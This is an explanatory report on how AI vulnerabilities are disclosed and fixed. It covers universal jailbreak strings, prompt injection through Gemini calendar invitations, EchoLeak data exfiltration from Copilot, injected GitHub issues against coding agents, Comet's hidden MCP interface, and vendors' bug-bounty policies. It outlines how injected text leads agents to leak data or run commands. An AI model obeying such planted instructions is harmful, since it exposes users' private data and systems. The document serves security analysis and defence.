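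The third disclosure concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests its maker trained it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to search automatically for strings of odd-looking text that made a model comply when added to a forbidden request. They then tried the strings on closed products, where at least one string worked for 86.6% of the test requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The paper's introduction gives a rate of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, nearly double the GPT-4 result.

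Zou and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic their preliminary results before publication. To limit harm, they left dangerous instructions out of the examples and wrote that they avoided quoting full attack strings. But an appendix reproduces complete exchanges, and the team released the code that generates new strings, so these omissions protected very little. Their better argument for publishing was that the method was simple, any determined team would have found it, and people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks widely. They also thought the danger would grow once models began to act on their own, and wanted developers to know about it before then.

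The researchers expected the printed examples to stop working soon because the vendors had seen them, but they did not know how vendors could adequately address the underlying weakness, "if at all". A model's refusal of one of the printed strings a month later would therefore not have shown that the vendor had solved the problem. Of the three flaws, only the one in OpenAI's and Google's interfaces came from particular features that a vendor could restrict.

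### Invitations that steered Gemini

By 2025, vendors had connected their chatbots to email, calendars and household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what a stranger could do to someone using Google's Gemini assistants. The stranger sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. When the user asks about the week's meetings, Gemini reads the title with the rest of the calendar and may treat it as a command, much as the models in the CHAI study obeyed printed signs.

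In one demonstration, Gemini opened the windows of the flat when the user thanked it for reading out the calendar. In others, it switched on a boiler, deleted an appointment, or started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The researchers describe 14 scenarios, some using emails or shared documents instead of invitations. They tested only their own accounts.

The attacks also had requirements that a short news story could easily omit. The user had to ask Gemini about the calendar, and usually say something more, such as "thanks". The attack that opened windows worked only if they were motorised and connected to Google Home, and the attacks that started other apps worked only on Android. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the Zoom attack, adds that a calendar query did not guarantee the planted instructions would take effect.

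The researchers reported their findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, which would have ended in late May, and met them online in March. On 26 June it asked them to include a statement in the paper, which appeared in August, more than five months after the report. According to the statement, Gemini prompted users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handled suspicious links more strictly and used improved classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google had rerun the original attacks and many variations in its own tests, and had deployed the defences to all users before publication.

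Google thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had sent it videos of the attacks working on its products. Intel had used the same word to dismiss a flaw whose details Niels Ferguson withheld. Google's statement also said that the researchers had helped it "shut down" a new attack and that it had "substantially hardened" its assistants. "Substantially hardened" is the safer description, because tests on known attacks and their variations can't rule out new ones.

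### What "very likely" measured

Nassi and his colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the possible damage to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four scores. They combined this with a likelihood score, then rated the scenarios again, assuming the assistant had a full set of defences.

| Scenarios | Risk at first | Risk with defences |
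|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Toxic content, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The abstract puts 73% of the threats at high to critical risk, but the list puts ten out of 14, or 71%, at that level. The difference may come from counting the video attack twice, since the researchers delivered it by both invitation and email. More importantly, the paper describes the worm, which would spread by emailing itself to the victim's contacts, as something attackers could build from the email attack.

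"Likelihood" is a misleading name for what the researchers measured. They averaged six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. Like the list of dangers on the phantom attacks' project page, the average covers how easy an attack is but not how often anyone would try one. The scores show only that someone with a laptop and modest skills could carry out an attack, but a reader who sees "very likely" beside "critical" will probably expect attacks soon.

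The lower ratings are also estimates rather than test results. The researchers assumed that getting past all the defences would take a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge and several months. That gives scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in less than a month, the average would rise to 1.33, and the six scenarios now rated medium would return to high. The calculation also used defences that the researchers had proposed themselves, which overlapped with Google's but were not the same. The table therefore does not measure how safe Gemini was after Google's changes.

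### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot leak that material. The email contained instructions worded as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email, Copilot put private data into a web address in its answer. The recipient's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

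Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. The victim did have to use Copilot, though. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) includes an employee who asks Copilot questions at least occasionally. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) instead says that Copilot scans emails in the background, which makes it sound as though receiving the email was enough.

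The main advance in EchoLeak, described as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, was that the victim no longer had to click on a link. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Copilot was one of them. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher reported in February 2024 that a malicious email could make Copilot hide private data in a link, and Microsoft fixed that flaw in July. The earlier attack required the victim to click on the link.

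Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month, and both companies published on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long, and said it took time to find and educate the right teams at Microsoft because the flaw was so new. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft issued "emergency patches", but their timeline shows that the work took months. Customers did not have to do anything to get the repair.

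### A score of 9.3 and nothing to install

EchoLeak received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, but until recently it might not have. Microsoft explained in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that cloud companies traditionally announced a flaw only if customers had to act. It promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its hosted services even when customers don't have to do anything. Microsoft also lets customers filter out entries that require no action, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". The number covers a particular weakness in Copilot, not prompt injection in general, so it avoids much of the difficulty that Spring and colleagues had with a number for gradient descent.

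Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both treated it as a network attack that needed no login or user action, so they must have disagreed about something else, perhaps how far the damage could spread. Neither score reflects that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the public first saw the number. A security manager who saw only "9.3, critical" on 11 June would have looked for a patch that did not exist. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* avoided this problem by explaining that users needed to do nothing further and that Microsoft had published the entry only for transparency.

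Aim, which found the flaw, knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, according to its own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). It therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, since it could have advised customers to do little except stop using Copilot.

They also had to take Microsoft's word for what had happened before the fix. The company said no customers were affected, but the attack could make Copilot conceal which email had caused the leak, and the stolen data left through one of Microsoft's own services. The same problem arose that summer with ShadowLeak, a flaw in a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's computers, so a company watching its own machines might have seen no sign of the leak. OpenAI received the report in June and fixed the flaw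 in early August.

Aim's publicity was more alarming than this record justified. Gruss told Goldman that he "would be terrified" if he ran a company introducing AI agents, and Fortune put the phrase in its headline. Aim sold protection for AI agents, and its account of the flaw ends by recommending the product. Readers deserved to know about that interest, but Goldman mentioned only that Aim was offering its clients interim protection. Her article did report near the start that Microsoft had fixed the problem and that customers were unaffected.

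### Coding agents in 2026

An important disclosure in 2026 involved three vendors and concerned coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Many projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, let an agent read and respond to bug reports before any person has looked at them. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project. Elad Meged of Novee Security put instructions in such reports and tested them on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own projects, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026).

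Meged blamed the models less than the ordinary software around them, often called a harness, which decides which of the model's commands a coding agent runs and where to send the results. In one case the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output because that was the default. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they exposed passwords and keys. This part of the problem is much more like the VirtualBox case than a misread road sign, because programmers can find the faulty decision and change it.

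All three companies had fixed the reported flaws by the time Novee presented them in August, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reported. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic paid a bounty for each finding in Claude Code and patched it. Each patch showed Meged where the boundary now lay, and so where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets by a route that had survived every earlier fix.
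- Google described its change to Gemini CLI as an "Update to the Trust Model". The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, because the agent could expose a credential that might have let an attacker alter the project's code, and through it reach other organisations.
- OpenAI corrected an error that let one run of its Codex agent leave instructions for the next in AGENTS.md, a file that Codex trusts.

Meged called Anthropic's payments fair and its fixes competent, but he thought paying for each bypass separately sends the wrong signal. The company can regard each report as closed while the underlying weakness remains. He preferred Google's wording because in it the company admitted a design problem.

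OpenAI had taken a different view of another report about the same file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by NVIDIA's security team, described how a malicious software library could rewrite AGENTS.md and make Codex add unwanted code while hiding the change. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk. That was reasonable, since a programmer who installs a malicious library has already let the attacker run code, as NVIDIA conceded. In Novee's case, the attacker started with only a public bug report. Whether instructions in AGENTS.md count as a vulnerability therefore depends on how they got there.

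Unlike Copilot's customers, some users of these agents had to act themselves, because vendors can repair their own software but can't quickly change every customer's settings. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reported that Novee had found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects, and urged companies to review their own and limit what each agent's credentials allow. Help Net Security overstated the risk by telling readers that any organisation using one of the agents as supplied "carries the same exposure". After the fixes, exposure depended on the version and the settings.

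Other researchers attacked the same products that summer. In June, Mozilla's bug-hunting group described a project whose harmless-looking setup instructions led an agent such as Claude Code to fetch and run an attacker's program (Help Net Security, *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, 2026). In July, the AI Now Institute, a research group, made Claude Code and Codex run malicious code by asking them to check a booby-trapped library for security problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, this worked in modes where the agent runs commands without asking if it judges them safe. Developers could reduce the danger immediately by approving commands themselves and treating unfamiliar instructions as untrusted.

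### Deadlines without a complete fix

Gruss told Goldman that a lasting repair for flaws like EchoLeak would require a redesign, because agents process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. If Aim had waited for a redesign before publishing, it might still not have published. A deadline for such a flaw can apply only to what the vendor can do in that time, such as closing the reported route, adding a confirmation step or telling users what to avoid.

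The best evidence that a publication deadline helps comes from Google. Its full statement to Nassi and colleagues described "accelerating mitigations already in progress in preparation for the coordinated disclosure". A company that wants to look diligent has little reason to credit an approaching publication date, though it may exaggerate its speed. Google could not eliminate prompt injection by August 2025, but users got the extra confirmations sooner than they otherwise would have.

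EchoLeak is evidence against a rigid deadline. Ninety days after the January report, Microsoft was still working on its first attempt at a fix. Publishing the method then would have given attackers a working attack on companies that had no setting to stop it. Under the 30-day limit that Project Zero will apply to its own findings from 2028, the details would have come out by early March at the latest. Aim could have announced only that a flaw existed, as Project Zero does, but customers could have done almost nothing in response. Waiting was the better choice, although it depended on Aim's belief that Microsoft was making a serious effort.

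Advance notice let vendors block the example jailbreak strings, but anyone with the released code could make more, so a longer embargo would have helped little. Publication was still useful to developers deciding whether to let a model send money or run commands, because they learned not to rely on the model's refusals.

A vendor can also meet every deadline while the same kind of flaw keeps returning. Microsoft fixed the Copilot email flaw of 2024 and then EchoLeak. In 2026 it published *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, both for flaws that could disclose information because Copilot failed to neutralise certain input. In each entry, Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that users need do nothing. That may be true of each flaw, but a company deciding how much of its email Copilot should read needs to know about all four.

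## Disputes over how serious a finding is, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft accepted that EchoLeak was critical and fixed it before Aim published. Finders and vendors often agree on much less. Perplexity called one security company's report on its browser fake, and Anthropic accused another company of exaggerating what its AI agents had found. In both disputes, the companies with the best evidence also had products to sell. When Anthropic published its own results on encryption in November 2026, outside experts issued an assessment the same day, which made the company's claims much easier to check. Two days later, officials warned of a different discovery that outsiders could not check.

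### A hidden interface in Comet

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can carry out tasks for the user. Browsers normally keep websites and extensions (small add-on programs) away from the rest of the computer. In November 2025 SquareX, which sells browser security, reported in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that one of Comet's built-in extensions could run any command on the user's computer. It could do this through an interface that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs. Users could not see this extension in Comet's list or switch it off.

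The extension accepted commands only from Perplexity's own web addresses, so to use the interface an attacker first had to exploit a flaw in Perplexity's site, intercept the user's connection or get into the company's systems. For their demonstration, SquareX's researchers instead switched on Comet's developer mode, installed a fake extension by hand and used it to run ransomware. They did this to show the misuse "without compromising Perplexity", according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*.

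Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, called SquareX's report of a vulnerability in the Comet browser "entirely false" in a written reply quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. He objected that a person had carried out the steps in the video and that Comet prompts users for consent before it runs local commands. Perplexity also called the scenario "contrived", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. SquareX answered that its researchers had never received a permission request from Comet and that three outsiders had repeated the attack.

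Soon after SquareX published on 19 November, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. It later acknowledged the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". The update makes it hard to accept that the report was "entirely false", since it shows that the interface existed. But a company may sensibly remove a feature that carries a small risk, so the update does not show that the danger was large.

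In SecurityBuzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security company, said the demonstrated attack "requires clearing a significant bar". Someone who can talk a user into installing malware by hand can already do a lot of harm. SquareX had a better argument about what the interface added. An attacker who took over the website of Comet's maker could have gained control of users' computers, whereas an ordinary browser would still block most access to users' files after the same kind of break-in.

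The risk therefore depended mainly on how likely a break-in at Perplexity was, and SquareX had no evidence about that. SquareX nevertheless described the question as "not if but when Perplexity will be compromised" in its press release, reproduced in TechIntelPro's *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust*. Perplexity reasonably replied that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards. Users didn't know about them either, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no outside testing or audits of Comet.

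The two companies also disagreed about the private report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and had heard nothing when it published 15 days later. Perplexity says it received a link to a Google document that it could not open, asked for access and got no answer. Whichever account is right, 15 days is a short wait. Perplexity disabled the interface quickly once it had the details, so one more message from either company might have protected users before the attack became public.

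TechRadar warned in the headline of *Perplexity's Comet AI browser may have some concerning security flaws* that a hacker could hijack the reader's device, but mentioned only in the text that the attacker would need to compromise Perplexity's site. A later TechRadar headline featured Perplexity's charge of "fake news". Neither headline accurately described what SquareX found, so someone who read only the headlines would have thought that devices were being hijacked, and later that the report was a hoax.

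### Twelve hours at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents were the attackers' tools, and the weaknesses were in ordinary business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, not in a model. Abdullahi's (2026) headline, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, made this fairly clear by specifying "Business Systems".

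*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that it reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached source code, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

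Accounts differ on what happened before the claimed 12-hour hack. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the outside tools only after failing, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post story. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes those days as a failed attempt by human researchers, after which the agents succeeded. That version makes the agents look better than people at the same task. If Anthropic's account is right, the target had also changed, so readers can learn little from the comparison about how good the agents were.

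Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security, and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied in its draft report that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. That reply doesn't address whether Cathedral's disclosure was complete. A spokesperson for Cathedral declined to comment further, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The agents' activity logs could probably show whether it was, but only the two companies are likely to have them.

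The main national security question is how much the employees' messages would help a foreign government. Stolen weights would let a rival run the model, but the value of the messages depends on their contents, which outsiders have not seen. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. But three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, so the official was not a neutral judge of its work.

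Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, was closer to neutral. He reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and considered the finding serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a problem across the industry, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment supports Cathedral's claim that it had found something important, and is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the most sensitive material was safe. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, but it is unclear how much the monitoring missed.

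Cathedral handled the repair well. It told Anthropic and the software's makers in early October, about three weeks before the story appeared, and Anthropic kept the affected tools switched off until the makers confirmed their fixes. But nobody has publicly named the products, so their other customers cannot check whether someone used the same flaws against them. Chowdhary's claim that every company that buys software "now has the same exposed surface" goes far beyond the evidence, which concerns a few products that their makers have since fixed.

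### Who profits from a frightening finding

On its page about Comet, SquareX first invites readers to secure their AI browser with SquareX, then explains the attack. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. TechRadar mistakenly gave that figure as Anthropic's valuation, which hid how much money depended on Cathedral's reputation.

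These motives differ from MedSec's, which was to share in the profit from a fall in one company's shares. A company that sells protection benefits if the danger seems to threaten everyone. That may be why Cathedral's draft called its findings a wake-up call "for every company in America", and why SquareX treated a break-in at Perplexity as inevitable. The exaggeration to watch for is therefore generalizing from one product to all of them. The technical finding may still be sound, as it partly was in both cases.

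Naming a famous company also brings attention. In the Newsweek article *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reported that the company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, a standard Anthropic introduced. Other companies, including Amazon Web Services, had written the software, and the researchers did not report breaking into Anthropic. The article appeared six days after Anthropic's shares began trading. A security manager needed to know which products to update, but the headline named the wrong company. The article itself was more useful, because it reported that five publicly identified flaws had fixes and that many of the privately reported ones did not.

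Vendors have the opposite incentive. Perplexity wanted people to keep using its browser, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Cathedral's story broke. But an AI company can also gain from alarm about its own product, because calling a model dangerous suggests that it is powerful. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, it warned of severe consequences if such hacking abilities spread. A month later, Vicens reported in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that many security specialists thought governments had overreacted. They accepted that the model was better at finding flaws, but said that checking and fixing them was harder.

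### The lattice papers

Anthropic reported another finding on 30 November 2026, in four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about these grids seem too hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM for setting up secure connections and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on such problems. An unreleased Claude model had discovered a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any earlier method.

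The word "faster" could easily mislead, because the result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the work grows as keys get longer. The new method is faster only with keys far longer than anyone uses. Anthropic explained in a statement, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, that the method is much slower than existing attacks with keys of ordinary size. The company said that nothing in use was at risk, but that it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of "structured" lattices, which both standards rely on. The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

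The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from universities and companies, published an assessment the same day. It estimated that attacking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expected others to improve the attack, but said it was an open question whether improvements could ever threaten the real standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, the methods designed to resist quantum computers, and to combine methods based on different mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal, the panel also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued both standards, to prioritise standardising a wider variety of methods,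 even if some are less efficient.

Without the advice to keep switching to the new encryption, a company that read that AI had found a weakness in it might have overreacted and stopped installing it. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the panel, pointed out that such a company would remain on older methods like RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

The panel was not fully independent. Anthropic had shown the findings to several members beforehand, and some had their own interest in lattices. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both standards. This is hard to avoid, because the people who can judge such work usually built the field. Publication matters more here than the panel's neutrality. Anthropic released all four papers, with proofs that a computer can check, so sceptics can look for mistakes without trusting Anthropic or the panel. They can also see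 that the attack is infeasible without having to run it.

Even accurate figures changed as others reported them. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That number also has 302 digits, so NPR may have reported a count of operations as a count of qubits. *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions billions of qubits instead. Readers cannot tell from these accounts whether the machine would have to be impossibly large or run for an impossibly long time. Both accounts still lead to the right conclusion. NPR also disclosed that Anthropic supports it financially.

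The assessment came too late to prevent several days of rumours. On the Friday before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming breakthrough, though he added that it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the panel's website with no explanation. He later said the post was not an announcement, but people were already speculating that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Anthropic could have avoided much of this by announcing a publication date and saying at the same time that no system in use was affected.

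Anthropic had handled a similar release more smoothly in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method, and said in its opening summary that the findings did not affect production systems. Anthropic had coordinated publication with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Because HAWK was still a candidate, its developers had no users to protect while they considered the result.

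### A warning without details

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said recent discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

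Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, The Record reported, though many people had assumed that the warning was about those papers. The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called one of the discoveries new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, but would not describe it, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Several AI companies had reported their findings privately to the US government. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that officials named neither the companies nor any broken encryption.

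The two American statements are compatible. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and one that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate but narrow. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it years later, so organisations that must keep data secret for a long time may need to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption yet. But a bank or a hospital cannot tell from the wording which of these situations it is in.

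People guessed at the missing details. The investor Nic Carter suggested that someone might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind older encryption, or that the NSA was worried about lattices after all, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that American technology firms had warned that the internet's encryption "is no longer safe", but the firms' joint statement, as LBC quoted it, called only for faster migration. The officials' denial suggests that LBC exaggerated, but nobody outside can prove it without the details.

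There is a good case for the secrecy. Schneier's 2001 rule was not to publish hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, and replacing encryption takes years. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some of it is in hardware that owners cannot update. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most of the work was done. The officials also followed part of Scott Culp's advice by giving the remedy without the method of attack. They told organisations to list where they use vulnerable encryption, replace it, and isolate whatever they cannot replace. The NCSC kept its 2031 target for the most important systems and asked most users for "a measured approach".

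Culp also wanted researchers to describe a flaw's effect, but the officials said very little about that. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Cloudflare supplies post-quantum encryption, so his endorsement is not independent, even if it is sincere. Governments could instead show the findings in confidence to outside cryptographers and let them publish, under their own names, which kinds of system are at risk and roughly how soon. Attackers would learn something from that, perhaps where to look. But if AI models rediscover flaws as quickly as Silvanovich believes, the secret may get out before the migration is finished, and organisations need to know which systems to replace first.

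## AI companies' disclosure policies and the proposals to improve them

SquareX and Perplexity disagreed about whether Perplexity had received a readable report, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules. A written disclosure policy can prevent some of these disputes by stating where to send a report, which flaws qualify and when the finder may publish. Many AI companies have no such policy, and most existing policies leave out AI.

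### A survey of 264 companies

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), at the University of Edinburgh, studied 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They chose the companies from AI product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, maintains for corporate buyers, which excluded firms that merely advertise themselves as AI businesses. For each company, they searched its own site, the web, the main bug bounty platforms and the standard file in which websites give a security contact.

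The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). They may have missed a few contacts, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% offered little more than an email address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. The researchers split what these policies said about AI into 422 short passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

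A company whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Piao and colleagues call 115 companies of this kind "silent". They call another 103 "restrictive", though only seven of those refused AI reports outright and the other 96 had no reporting channel.

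### What vendors exclude

The policies mentioned particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times. The table shows how often companies accepted or excluded some of them.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
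| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that expose data or trade secrets, and often exclude flaws that only make the model produce bad text. These patterns rest on small numbers, however. The 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples comes from five mentions among 264 companies. Because so few policies mention these attacks, a researcher who fools a camera with a sticker will rarely learn from a policy whether the company accepts such reports.

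Vendors most often excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable effect on security (eight vendors) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five vendors said such results could not be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said no patch was possible.

Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. It also found jailbreaks hard to tell apart, which matters because its programme pays only the first person to report a flaw. Duplicates are a real difficulty, but the argument about sessions is weaker, because someone who extracts dangerous instructions from a chatbot can use them against people outside the conversation.

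The study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in which Google argues that a security hole needs a fix, while a risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature that should stay on, with protections against large-scale misuse. Mobileye made a similar argument in defence of a camera that accepted projected signs. But Google accepts reports of such risks and pays for some, so a company can consider a weakness inherent in its product and still want to hear about it.

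### Seven years behind the research

Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors updated their policies faster for chatbots. Piao and colleagues write that the software company Asana accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, but that date is probably wrong, because the term came into use only in 2022.

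They also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The gap is partly due to the data, because the incident database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists cover an offensive chatbot more readily than a quietly repaired leak. A company may also have handled AI flaws under its general terms for years before mentioning them in its policy.

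### What the companies ask for now

The study's data end in August 2025, and several large companies have since changed their terms. Google opened a separate AI bounty that October, with rewards of up to $20,000. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who compared reporting forms for *FLARE-AI*, found that Google accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sent complaints about content elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* therefore seems too broad in saying that the bounty excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues.

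OpenAI used to argue that model flaws did not suit a bug bounty because nobody could fix them directly. In March 2026 it began paying for reports of some of these flaws, including attacks in which text from a stranger hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

This rule encourages finders to count their attempts, which many of the researchers in earlier cases did not do. But the announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries. The threshold is also a poor measure of harm, since an attacker who emails a thousand people needs only a small share of the attempts to work.

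Jailbreaks remain outside this public programme, but in a private one OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats all of its biological safety tests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also seeks universal jailbreaks. Both companies therefore take the worst jailbreaks seriously, though their general terms exclude them and neither company treats them as ordinary vulnerabilities. OpenAI's policy is not to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations.

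Anthropic's main bug bounty requires a working demonstration, and the company may close theoretical reports written by AI. Its May 2026 terms also mention a project to fix a whole group of flaws that let Claude Code run commands without the user's permission. When Elad Meged complained that summer that Anthropic paid for one bypass at a time, the company had evidently already seen at least part of the problem.

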